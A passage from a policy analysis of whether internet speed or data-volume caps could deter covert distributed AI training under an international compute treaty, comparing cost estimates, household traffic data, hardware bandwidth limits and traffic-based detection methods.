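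Another of Rahman's estimates suggests that switching from whole replicas to a pipeline accounts for slightly more of the jump in cost than the slower connection does. A pipeline run at 100 Mbps would reach 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about the compute that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, for $2.32 billion. That is about $350 million per 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times the cost of using whole replicas at the same speed. Slowing the pipeline from 100 to 10 Mbps then makes it about 8 times more expensive. The comparison is rough because one run is several times larger than the other.

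Memory limits would not force a developer to change the design under a cap, because the 160-billion-parameter model in the 100 Mbps run fits in one node whatever the connection speed. On a line ten times slower, the run would need either about 190 inner steps between synchronisations instead of 19, or more compression. According to the formula for η_H, the extra inner steps would lose only about 5 per cent of the compute.

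The simulator must therefore penalise long intervals much more heavily elsewhere, likely in η_rep. Overall efficiency is 0.42 in the 10 Mbps run, with 1,541 replicas taking 4 inner steps, and 0.37 in the 100 Mbps run, with only 34 replicas taking 19. More replicas should drift apart more, so this result makes sense only if the penalty for drift rises steeply with the number of inner steps.

That penalty would have to be enormous to justify $2.79 billion. Whole replicas at 30 Mbps are 15 per cent efficient, and the cost of a run whose processors stay busy is inversely proportional to efficiency. At 10 Mbps, whole replicas would cost more than the pipeline only if their efficiency fell below about 0.6 per cent. Nothing in the controlled experiments suggests so large a drop. DiLoCo lost little quality at 500 inner steps with eight replicas, and in the SparseLoCo tests, tripling the product of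 inner steps and compression roughly doubled the compute needed. If efficiency fell to a quarter of the 30 Mbps value, the run would cost about $470 million. Rahman's own discussion of caps is more consistent with a figure like that than with the one in the table, since it describes DiLoCo as still workable on slower lines with more compression and more inner steps.

Pipelines may also perform better than in the simulator. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes a test in which a model with 8 billion parameters, split among machines in four regions, trained at least as fast as the same model in a single region. The slowest link between the regions carried 60 Mbps, compared with at least 16 Gbps within the single region. The method compresses activations a hundredfold, as Pluralis-8B's design did. At that ratio, the model failed to train at all with more common kinds of compression. But pipelines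 with many stages could perform worse. Under Rahman's cautious assumptions, losses from compressed activations leave only 56 per cent of the compute useful in a pipeline with eight stages, which cuts the quality-adjusted compute of a 2,000-node run by about half.

A cap of 10 Mbps would probably hinder training, but the 90-fold increase is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. The increase is at least about fourfold, because a run cannot be cheaper at 10 Mbps than at 30 Mbps.

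A small experiment in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) found a barrier at nearly the same speed, though for a different reason. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with 8 billion parameters on two machines and measured the traffic between them. They concluded that a limit of 1 megabyte per second, or 8 Mbps, would prevent training from finishing in a reasonable time. DiLoCo with 500 inner steps reduced the traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, which would still take 28 hours to send at that speed. But each exchange was large because the test used plain DiLoCo. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update for an 8-billion-parameter model would take less than four minutes to send at the same speed.

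### Extrapolation and the Covenant-72B result

Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 replicas, then extrapolated them to models up to 300 times as large and runs with up to 250 times as many replicas. The $30.7 million estimate involves about twice as many replicas as anyone had tested, and the $2.79 billion estimate nearly a hundred times as many. The evidence that ordinary speeds permit evasion is therefore stronger than the evidence that 10 Mbps nearly prevents it.

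Epoch AI extrapolated from some of the same experiments and estimated a smaller penalty. In those experiments, going from one replica to eight had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5, and Epoch assumed that every further eightfold increase would do the same. A run with 34 replicas would then need about twice the compute it would need in a data centre, with 625 about 3.5 times, and with 10,000 about 6 times. Rahman's figures are 2.7 times for 34 replicas and 6.6 times for 625. Neither curve has been tested with this many replicas, and the compute a developer needs could easily be half or double the estimates.

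Covenant-72B offered a partial check on the simulator, which until then had assumed 16-fold compression by default. Lidin and colleagues achieved 146-fold compression with little apparent loss, and Rahman raised the default to 150. New methods can quickly make such estimates outdated, and in this case the change made evasion cheaper.

The quality of Covenant-72B also suggests that the simulator's penalties are too severe. In the simulator, a model with 91 billion parameters, 23 replicas and 7 inner steps has an efficiency of 54 per cent. Covenant-72B was smaller and took 30 inner steps, with slightly fewer replicas, so its simulated efficiency would probably be lower. Its 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP would then have been equivalent to at most 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a data centre, yet it matched K2, which took about twice that. Newer and better-filtered text may explain much of the difference. The standard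 was also not high, and Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model a user would have been glad to have in 2023 or 2024. Still, the result gives no sign that the real losses are larger than the simulated ones.

### Two years, unlimited text and reliable machines

The limit of 740 days comes from a formula by Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

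The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. If they are high, a developer does better to start later with better chips, better methods and more money. At today's rates the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman gets two years by assuming the treaty has slowed hardware progress to 6 per cent a year, software progress to 50 per cent and growth in spending to 3 per cent.

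That is a fair assumption for someone evading the treaty, but the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies now, while progress is fast. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in four and a half months would take more than five times the hardware and cost at least $166 million on a 100 Mbps line. Epoch AI has also put the economic limit on the length of a run at about nine months, at which the cost would be at least $83 million. Rahman maintains that even six-month runs would pass the relevant thresholds by wide margins. This is true of the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but the $30.7 million run would get only a quarter of the way to 10^25 in six months.

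Longer runs also give informers and inspectors more time. A developer can finish sooner by using more nodes, but then there are more sites to find and more people who know about them.

The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of good text. Rahman concedes that this is generous and that the largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens, more than anyone has collected from the open web. Even the $30.7 million run, which trains a 160-billion-parameter model with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, needs about 28 trillion tokens, about as much text as leading developers have used. The $3.8 billion run, which reaches 10^26 FLOP, would need about 235 trillion. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the figure for Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the largest models whose training Meta has described, at just over 30 trillion. A developer can reuse text, but the simulator leaves out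 the diminishing returns from doing so. The estimates for 10^26 FLOP therefore overstate how good a model the money would buy, at any connection speed.

Rahman also assumes that all nodes finish their work and report at the same moment. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, it had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. At that rate, the $30.7 million network would have a failure about every four days, and the 10 Mbps network about one an hour. Failures might be more frequent in practice, because Meta's machines were in a professionally run data centre. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the other nodes carry on when one fails, so failures would hardly slow the training. But somebody would have to visit the sites to repair the machines, which would make the run harder to keep secret.

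### Epoch AI's forecast for open networks

The simulated developer can buy all the chips it needs. In December 2025, Epoch AI considered networks without that buying power, such as volunteer projects and small companies that recruit contributors in public. It concluded that bandwidth probably won't limit the size of these networks' training runs any time soon, but that their organisers will struggle to gather enough chips.

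The argument about bandwidth starts from INTELLECT-1, which used only 100 inner steps and 8-bit rounding. Rounding to four bits and sending a quarter of the entries would make each update eight times smaller, so the same connections could support training a model eight times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model eight times larger should be trained with 64 times the compute. Continuing to train while updates are being sent would allow about another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would raise training compute from 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold.

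The calculation assumes connections like those INTELLECT-1 used, which had to carry about 300 Mbps in each direction. The same savings could instead let the original 10-billion-parameter model train at full speed on about 7.5 Mbps. A 10 Mbps cap would therefore leave little room for the growth Epoch AI found possible, unless developers compressed their updates further, as Covenant AI has since done.

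On chips, Epoch AI found that the largest runs over the internet had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models. They were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for so long, and it used two older networks to judge how far such projects might get:

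| Comparison | Size | Training run it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second | 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days |
| Bitcoin | About $30 billion of equipment | 3 × 10^27 FLOP |

From these it concluded that the largest training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times. A factor of 30 implies a starting speed of about 8 × 10^16 operations per second, close to the rate at which Covenant-72B trained. Epoch AI credits Covenant AI's network with a much higher speed, and Folding@home was less than three times as fast as that.

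Both comparisons make distributed AI training look easier than it is. Folding@home's volunteers could work on separate pieces of a problem, but training replicas have to be averaged, which wastes some of their computation. By Epoch AI's own rule, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP split across 10,000 replicas would have an effective compute of only about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Bitcoin grew because miners earn money from every machine they add, whereas a training network has to find someone willing to pay for the model. Bitcoin's specialised machines also cannot train models, so the comparison only shows how much investment an open network can attract.

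### The forecast against 2026

Growth fell far short of a 20-fold yearly rate in the eleven months between the forecast and early December 2026. The largest runs of 2025 used up to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP by Epoch AI's count, so the trend pointed to about 10^25 by December. Covenant-72B, the largest documented run of 2026, used 4.8 × 10^23. In July, Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion piece by a supporter of such projects, still gave a 72-billion-parameter model as the record. The results so far fit Epoch AI's doubts better than its trend line, although eleven months is a short period and a single large project could restore the trend.

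Covenant-72B's training run is still about 1,000 times smaller than the largest run whose compute is known. Grok 4 remains the largest, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's more recent figures. Leading developers have since released stronger models without revealing their compute. If the compute of the largest run grew fivefold a year over the 17 months from July 2025, when Grok 4 appeared, to December 2026, it rose about tenfold, and the true gap is closer to 10,000 times.

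Data centres have meanwhile grown faster than the open networks. The December 2025 article put the largest site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and the later figure is roughly 700,000. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site could repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month, and expected the largest site to be capable of more than twice as many runs by the end of 2026.

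Companies that own sites like these have no reason to use household lines. Even if they ran short of electricity in one place, they could connect several sites with their own links, which a cap on the public internet wouldn't affect. Epoch AI modelled a training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of what it would cost to build the data centres.

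### Whether chips or bandwidth set the limit

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a shortage of chips means something different to each kind of developer. At 100 Mbps, Rahman's evader needs about 540 H100-equivalents to reach 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing power at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, so the evader would need about one in every 29,000. According to Epoch AI's more recent figures, the five largest cloud and internet companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which leaves several million H100-equivalents with other owners. Epoch AI also notes that a large part of the total is not used by the leading AI laboratories.

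An open network has a harder task because it must persuade owners to lend their machines or pay them more than other customers would. Pluralis-8B had more applicants than places, but its network had the capacity of only about 40 H100s. Training a frontier model this way would take hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, and chips are clearly scarcer than bandwidth for that purpose.

In Rahman's simulation, a developer on 10 Mbps lines makes up for the lost bandwidth with more hardware, and needs about 49,300 H100-equivalents instead of 540. This would be only a modest obstacle if governments did not track chips, because the developer could buy more. Tracking would make it a serious one. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the costs of evasion at today's speeds "unappealing, but not prohibitive" for a motivated developer. At 10 Mbps, they might well be prohibitive for a company, though probably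 not for a large state.

The number of sites rises with the number of chips, which affects how easily a run can stay hidden. In April 2026 MIRI argued that a secret network would need tens of thousands of nodes and that some of the technicians who visited them would talk. In Rahman's published results, the number is a few dozen for 10^25 FLOP and under 5,000 for 10^26, both at 100 Mbps. A handful of trusted engineers could maintain a few dozen nodes, but the 3,000 nodes of the 10 Mbps run would need a large staff.

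## Household internet use and who a cap would affect

In Rahman's simulation, a hidden run becomes very expensive only when connections slow to about 10 Mbps. A cap against hidden nodes has to cover nearly everyone, so its effect on ordinary customers matters as much as its effect on training.

### A 10 Mbps limit and ordinary use

The American standard for broadband is 100 Mbps down and 20 Mbps up. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecommunications regulator, adopted it in 2024 to replace a 2015 standard of 25 down and 3 up. According to Converge Digest's *FCC increases broadband speed benchmark to 100/20 Mbps*, the commission based the change on the rules of public subsidy programmes, how people used their lines and what providers were already selling. The FCC uses the standard as a measure in an annual report and does not require providers to supply that speed. In August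 the FCC (2026) found that 96.9 per cent of Americans could get it from a land-based service. About 10.6 million could not, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026).

A 10 Mbps limit in both directions would reduce the 96.9 per cent to zero. It would also fall short of the 2015 download standard and the FCC's 35 Mbps benchmark for 5G phones. A 10 Mbps limit on uploads alone would be less drastic, since it is half the present upload standard but three times the old one. Some cable customers have upload speeds little higher than 10 Mbps today. OpenVault's *Faster Speeds Help Upstream Usage Hit the Gas* (2026) describes a cable network whose customers had an average upload speed of 17.3 Mbps at the end of 2025.

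Most single activities would still work at 10 Mbps. *Comcast Guts Its Unpopular Internet Data Caps* (Pressman, 2016) reports that Comcast equated the 1 TB monthly allowance it set in 2016 with about 700 hours of high-definition video. That works out at 3.2 Mbps per stream, so a capped line could carry three streams. ConsumerAffairs' *Cord cutting 2.0* puts the requirement for streaming television much higher, at 25 Mbps, which is closer to what the highest-resolution video needs. A video call takes a few megabits per second each way and would work unless someone else in the house was running a backup. Backups and large downloads would slow down the most. Uploading 100 GB of photographs takes about four hours on the average American line and would take 22 hours at 10 Mbps.

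A speed cap slows the short bursts typical of household use but leaves room for the steady stream typical of training. Bennett (2026) reports in *Chorus data use climbs. Spark takes 5G lead in latest report* that Chorus, New Zealand's main fibre network, carried a record 4.9 terabits per second during an update to the game Fortnite. That is only about 4 Mbps for each of its 1.15 million fibre connections, less than half of what the cap would allow. The average was this low because most households were using very little while some were using a great deal.

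Customers would certainly notice the cap. *Broadband Usage in 4Q 2025* (2026), from the broadband industry blog POTs and PANs, reports that 87.4 per cent of American customers buy 200 Mbps or more, so the cap would take away at least 95 per cent of the download speed those customers pay for. Rahman calls restrictions of this kind "politically unpalatable" and rates their burden on uninvolved people as extreme.

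The industry is pressing for faster lines. In June 2026 the Fiber Broadband Association, a trade group, asked the FCC to raise its broadband standard of 100 Mbps down and 20 Mbps up. Its letter lists distributed model training among the uses that will need better networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FBA Urges FCC to Set Higher Broadband Speeds as AI Expands* (2026). In August the FCC kept the standard and abandoned its long-term goal of 1 Gbps down and 500 Mbps up, on the grounds that the goal was unfair to slower technologies.

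### A month of household traffic and a month of training

Data volume distinguishes the two kinds of use much better. Rahman estimates that a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP, on nodes of at most 16 H100-equivalents, needs less than 40 Mbps per node. A node that averaged 40 Mbps in each direction would send about 13 TB in 30 days and receive the same amount.

The household figures come mainly from OpenVault, which measures traffic for broadband providers and sells them tools for managing it. Its data cover millions of subscribers. The American averages below, from OpenVault's *Upstream Ascending* (2026), are for cable customers in the second quarter of 2026.

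| | Sent per month | Received per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average US cable customer | 58 GB | 653 GB | 711 GB |
| Median US cable customer | – | – | 482 GB |
| Average Chorus fibre line, September 2026 | – | – | 741 GB |
| Node at 40 Mbps each way | 13,000 GB | 13,000 GB | 26,000 GB |

The node moves 54 times as much data as the median customer. The gap is much larger for uploads, where the node sends over 220 times as much as the average customer. The average cable plan provides 47.3 Mbps of upload capacity. The average customer's uploads amount to a steady 0.18 Mbps, or 0.4 per cent of that capacity, while the node would use 85 per cent.

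People with faster connections mostly finish their uploads sooner rather than sending much more data. OpenVault compared cable customers, who could upload at 17.3 Mbps, with fibre customers on the same network, who could upload at 677 Mbps. The fibre customers had nearly 40 times the speed but sent only 66 per cent more data, 93 GB a month against 56 GB.

However, household traffic is slowly becoming more like training traffic. In 2019 cable customers downloaded 16.6 times as much as they uploaded, and the ratio has since fallen to 11.2. Average uploads reached 59.4 GB in the third quarter of 2026, up from 48 GB a year earlier, according to Telecompaper's *Global Q3 uploads reach over 59.4 GB per subscriber*. OpenVault attributes this to security cameras, devices that copy files to the cloud, and AI tools. But at the 19 per cent annual growth that OpenVault found in the spring, the average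 customer's uploads would take about 30 years to reach 13 TB a month.

### Allowances that providers have dropped

Internet providers have long sold plans with monthly data allowances, so they know how to meter their customers. Comcast, long the largest American provider, introduced a 250 GB allowance in 2008, raised its allowance from 300 GB to 1 TB in 2016 while regulators were scrutinising the practice, and later raised it to 1.2 TB. According to MediaPost's *Comcast's New Plans Scrap Controversial Data Caps*, the final allowance applied in 26 states, and customers who exceeded it generally paid $10 for each additional 50 GB.

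Charges like these would not have stopped a funded developer. At that rate, with no ceiling on the bill, 26 TB a month would have cost a little under $5,000, while the hardware in each of the 34 nodes of Rahman's 10^25 FLOP design costs about $900,000. A volume cap meant to restrict training would therefore have to cut off or slow the connection at the limit, which is harsher than customers were used to.

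Data allowances are also disappearing. Comcast left them out of all its new plans in 2025, though customers could stay on older plans (Cord Cutters News, *Comcast Ends Data Caps As All Plans Get Unlimited Internet*). Sparklight, which has about a million customers, advertises unlimited data on every current home plan (*No-Contract Home Internet Plans Now Come With Speeds up to 6 Gigs*, 2026). Charter, which sells internet service as Spectrum, has taken over Cox's territory and is advertising "no data caps" to the some 6 million subscribers there (White, *Your New Internet and Mobile Provider Spectrum Says ‘Hi!’*).

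Competition makes it hard for any one company to return to volume caps. Neenan (2026), in *Broadband Competition Not Letting Up for Cable*, quotes Comcast's finance chief complaining of new fibre companies that sell gigabit plans for $30 to $40 a month. A government that wanted caps would have to impose them on all providers at once.

### How many customers a monthly limit would catch

OpenVault publishes the share of cable customers whose total use exceeds each of several levels. POTs and PANs assumes about 120 million broadband subscribers in the United States. Multiplying that number by each share gives a rough count of the lawful customers each limit would affect. The last two columns show how the limit would affect a node that needs 26 TB.

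| Monthly limit, both directions | Share of customers above it | Customers caught | Average speed left to a node, each way | Cut in traffic the node needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 23.5% | 28 million | 1.5 Mbps | 26-fold |
| 2 TB | 5.9% | 7 million | 3.1 Mbps | 13-fold |
| 5 TB | 0.23% | 280,000 | 7.7 Mbps | 5-fold |

The counts are probably too low. They are based on cable customers' usage, and fibre customers use more. In the first quarter of 2026, 33.8 per cent of fibre customers used at least 1 TB, against 25.0 per cent of cable customers, according to OpenVault's *AI cloud sync driving 25.5% of uploads at 1 Gbps+ level*. Use also peaks in winter. At the end of 2025, 7.4 per cent of customers, or nearly 9 million, used more than 2 TB, according to POTs and PANs. Which customers are heavy users also changes from month to month, so more customers would reach the limit at some point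 in a year than in any single month.

Even so, the 5 TB row is the strongest argument for a cap. A speed cap of 10 Mbps in each direction lets a line carry at most 6.5 TB a month, so a 5 TB allowance would restrict a node that communicates around the clock slightly more. Yet the allowance would affect about one customer in 430, while the speed cap would affect practically all of them. Rahman's objection that caps are a burden is about cuts to consumer speeds, and it is much weaker against an allowance of this size.

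The volume cap, however, lets a node send each update at full speed, so a developer who does not overlap training with communication loses less time waiting than under a speed cap.

A fixed limit would also catch more people every year. The share of customers above 5 TB grew by 34 per cent in the year to spring 2026. If that continued, the 280,000 would become about 1.2 million in five years. This has already happened at 1 TB, which 4.1 per cent of cable customers exceeded in 2019. The regulator could raise the limit as household use grows, but each increase would also let the nodes transfer more data.

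A cap that counts only uploads might work better still. A monthly allowance of 1 TB is 17 times what the average cable customer uploads, and it would limit a node to an average of 3.1 Mbps. The Covenant-72B nodes would have exceeded it, because they uploaded about 4 TB a month, although most of their traffic was downloads. OpenVault does not publish the share of customers who upload more than 1 TB, but it must be smaller than the share whose total use exceeds 1 TB, and is probably far smaller. The cap would affect people with many cameras, large video files or a first full backup to make.

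### Business lines, faster plans and exemptions

The old allowances covered household plans, so a rule modelled on them would miss a developer who ordered a business line. The rule could also cover businesses, but household statistics would then be a poor guide to who it would affect. The averages that POTs and PANs cites include some small businesses, but a design studio or a clinic that backs up its records off site may lawfully send terabytes. Business use can also change quickly. OpenVault reported in May 2025 that traffic on the busiest days had more than doubled in both directions as workplaces reopened after the pandemic.

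Business lines would be easier for a regulator to oversee than household lines because there are fewer of them and each customer has a registered name and address. The regulator could ask the heaviest business users to state what they do with the data. The policy would then become a register of large data users, with the cap applied only to those who did not register.

Broadband prices support Rahman's objection that a faster line costs almost nothing compared with the chips. The FCC's 2026 benchmark for a reasonable price is about $96 a month for a 100/20 plan, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Sets 2026 Urban Rate Benchmarks for Broadband* (2025). Two years at that price cost about $2,300, or about 0.25 per cent of the hardware cost of one node. But the objection applies only to a cap that customers can pay to avoid. If the law set the same limit for every plan and applied it to each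 site as a whole rather than to each line, customers could not pay to avoid it.

A cap on everyone would need exemptions, and officials would have to check the applications. With a 5 TB cap, if all 280,000 affected customers applied and each case took an hour, the checks would occupy about 150 officials for a year, which a national regulator could manage. A 2 TB cap would require nearly 4,000 officials. Accuracy is a bigger worry, because even at 5 TB there would be about 8,000 lawful applicants for every node in a 34-node run. An hour of paperwork would not distinguish a node from an office with a plausible reason to move a lot of data, and visiting every applicant would take far longer.

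Without exemptions, a cap would burden a small group of people who had done nothing wrong, including some who work with large files for a living. They would have good reason to complain, though this would be a smaller political problem than slowing every connection in the country.

### Volunteers and funded developers

A volunteer with one graphics card usually relies on the household plan and has little reason to pay for another line. A cap's effect on that volunteer depends on the training method. Contributors to Pluralis-8B each moved about 15 TB a month, so a 5 TB limit would have cut their work by two thirds. Because the training used a pipeline, they could not have compensated by synchronising less often. A household limit would not have affected contributors who rented servers in data centres.

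A card that can hold a whole model would transfer far less data. With perhaps a hundredth of the computing power of a 16-H100 node and the same training settings, it would send about 130 GB a month and receive as much. Adding this to the average customer's 711 GB gives a total just under 1 TB. A cap that ordinary households could tolerate would not stop such a volunteer, but the model would have to fit in one card's memory, and thousands of cards would have to join for the run to be significant.

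For the funded developer, a 1 TB limit would be a serious obstacle on any line it covered. The 34-node design would have to go from 19 inner steps to about 500, or compress its updates much further, and nobody has tested that with so many replicas. But the limit would also restrict 28 million lawful customers. With a 5 TB limit, the developer would need about 100 inner steps and, based on Rahman's costs for slower lines, at least about four times the hardware budget. Many companies would give up at that price unless they could get an exemption or a business line without a limit for less. A government that ran the network itself could exempt its own sites.

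## Tests of recognising training from network traffic

Most of the heaviest users of consumer connections are doing nothing wrong, so a regulator looking for training nodes has to tell training apart from backups, video and office work. The best evidence that traffic can reveal training comes from inside known facilities, where inspectors know which machines they are watching and mainly have to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests.

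### A test on four chips

Training replicas have to exchange updates, whereas copies of a finished model can serve different users without communicating with each other. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. A replica that synchronised every ten seconds would send and receive about 270 gigabytes per second in total. A group of 72 chips answering questions would handle about 1.4 megabytes of text per second, nearly 200,000 times less.

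Their test in July 2026 was much smaller. They linked two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, over a 100 Gbps connection. A small program on each machine counted the bytes that passed and reported the count every 15 seconds.

| Activity | Traffic between the two machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, models of 3.7 and 8 billion parameters | 2 to 3 GB/s, continuously |
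| DiLoCo with 500 inner steps, 8 billion parameters | Almost none, with bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s |
| Answering text requests | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |

Two alarm levels were set from these readings: 1 MB/s at any time and 2 GB in any hour. DiLoCo cut total traffic about a hundredfold but still set off the 1 MB/s alarm, because its bursts were 150 to 200 times that level.

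That is good evidence about plain DiLoCo, but weaker evidence about methods that also compress the updates, like the one used for Covenant-72B. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that better training methods might stay below the limits.

Some lawful activity also produces traffic close to the alarm levels. The image test handled one request every two seconds, and at twice that rate it would probably have passed 1 MB/s. By the paper's estimate, the 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 to answer text questions would probably do so too. Loading a model onto the machines also exceeded the limit, though only briefly. An inspector would therefore have to set a different limit for each facility, based on the work it declares.

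The monitoring program ran on the inspected party's own computers, so that party could have changed the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable" and consider a more secure one essential for real use. The four chips tested also poorly represent a commercial service, which may split one model among dozens of chips on several machines. Those machines exchange intermediate results even when they are only answering requests, so training and inference traffic could differ less than in the test.

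The tests did not cover reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference and may produce traffic like that of inference. They also did not cover methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters and so produce much smaller updates.

### Fixed sets and limits in network hardware

An alarm is useful only if it recognises training, whereas a hard limit on the links between machines slows a prohibited run whether or not anybody notices it. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed such a limit in 2024 under the name "fixed set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a group of chips, or pod, with fast links inside and very slow links to everything outside. The chips would test for changes to the pod and stop working if somebody connected more chips. However, chips in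 large clusters fail regularly, and an operator must be able to replace them without disabling the rest.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap on the number of chips with which each chip can exchange data. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and communicate only with other identified chips, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap. Both designs probably need new chips or changes to the built-in software of existing ones.

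*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) proposes a version for chips already in use. Operators would divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with links of 400 Gbps or more inside each pod and about 1 Mbps between pods. Inspectors would confirm the arrangement with cameras and random visits, without needing to see the operator's code or models. The aim is to make large training runs take about 100 times as long.

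At 1 Mbps, loading a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each would take 13 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that periodically allows fast transfers, for instance once every 48 hours. The wait between transfers would also hamper reinforcement learning spread over many pods, since each pod could fetch an updated model only every two days.

The figure of 100 is plausible even with current training methods. With the settings of the Covenant-72B run, a node of 16 H100s needs about 20 Mbps to train at full speed, so a pod of 128 would need about 160 Mbps. A 1 Mbps link would slow the pod about 160-fold unless the developer synchronised far less often or compressed updates far more than anyone has shown to work. A public cap of 10 Mbps on a 16-chip node is much weaker, because it leaves each chip 80 times as much bandwidth as the pod's link would.

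*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is more sceptical, expecting only modest near-term benefits from fixed sets because DeepMind's methods have cut the communication that training needs by two orders of magnitude. O'Gara and colleagues share the concern. It applies fully to loose limits, including the 500 Mbps that Scher and Thiergart already considered too generous. A 1 Mbps limit on a large pod leaves more margin for such improvements, though another hundredfold reduction would use up most of it.

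Limits of this kind are also at an early stage of development. Ansari (2026) writes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that engineers have hardly examined the hardware mechanisms that policy proposals rely on. O'Gara and colleagues list the right pod size and external speed as open questions. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that a group called Amodo has since built a prototype that limits the bandwidth of a single tray of chips. It uses data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors, so the limit does not depend on software running on the main machine.

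### Network taps

Inspectors could learn more from the content of the machines' traffic than from its volume. A network tap copies the traffic on a link for later examination. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), tapping the connections of individual chips would reveal the most but would be very difficult. Taps between servers or racks are more practical but reveal less, and the machines may encrypt what they send one another.

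*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing the taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The proposed device computes a hash of each message, a short code that changes if anyone alters the message. The inspector keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the messages. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching messages in a secure facility. A separate cluster there repeats the computation to check that it gives the declared result.

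The inspector needs to check only a sample. If an operator has misreported a fraction p of its records, the chance that k random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total number of records. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

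Their design requires guards or cameras to make sure that no other link leaves the building. The taps would help to prove that a known data centre does only what it reports, but they would not help to find undeclared computing power, a problem the design leaves aside.

### What carries over to public lines

The 1 MB/s alarm would be useless on a household line because three high-definition video streams, or one at the highest resolution, can exceed that rate (8 Mbps). The hourly alarm would do little better. The average American cable customer moves 711 GB a month, which averages about 1 GB an hour, and a family streaming television in the evening would easily pass 2 GB in an hour.

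An alarm on uploads alone would be more useful. The average customer uploads less than 0.1 GB an hour, while a Covenant-72B node sent nearly 6 GB an hour and a contributor to Pluralis-8B sent about 8 GB. But a customer who backs up a computer at 57 Mbps sends 26 GB an hour until the backup finishes. Analysts would therefore have to look for lines that upload heavily for weeks, and even then they would also flag security cameras and businesses with off-site backups.

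Training traffic also exceeds other traffic by much less on public lines than inside a data centre. In the four-chip test, ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as answering text requests. On public lines, a training node that averages 40 Mbps in each direction uploads about 220 times as much as the average customer, and some lawful customers upload far more than the average.

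Inspectors in a data centre can demand access to messages and require the operator to keep the encryption keys, but an internet provider has no such access to its customers' traffic. It also knows nothing about its customers' machines, whereas a cloud company knows which chips a customer rents and how busy they are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) concludes that cloud companies can probably use data they already hold to tell large-scale training from inference.

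The harder problem is identifying which connections belong to the same training run, since a small node may be lawful on its own. An inspector can trace every cable in a data centre, but on the public internet each provider can see only its own customers' traffic, and a run may use several providers in several countries.

Timing might help to identify lines taking part in the same training run. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a now-expired working draft by Huawei engineers, describes an "on-off" pattern in which a few large transfers start simultaneously. Lines that repeatedly became busy at the same moments would be worth a closer look, but to find them somebody would have to collect and compare detailed traffic records from every provider. Many lawful programs also start at fixed times, and training has no single pattern.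 Covenant-72B nodes exchanged data about every 21 minutes, while Pluralis-8B nodes did so continuously. Those running the training can also alter its traffic patterns.

The addresses a node contacts are another clue, but how much they reveal depends on the design of the run. If nodes exchange updates directly, the records of one known node can be used to find the others. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded and downloaded files through commercial cloud storage, so the storage company was better placed than any internet provider to notice that the same files went to 20 places.

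### Classifiers for encrypted traffic

Network engineers have tried for years to identify what encrypted traffic contains, such as video, phone calls or malicious software. They train a classifier on labelled recordings of traffic and test it on other recordings. Test scores are often high, but several reviews have found that the recordings make the task too easy.

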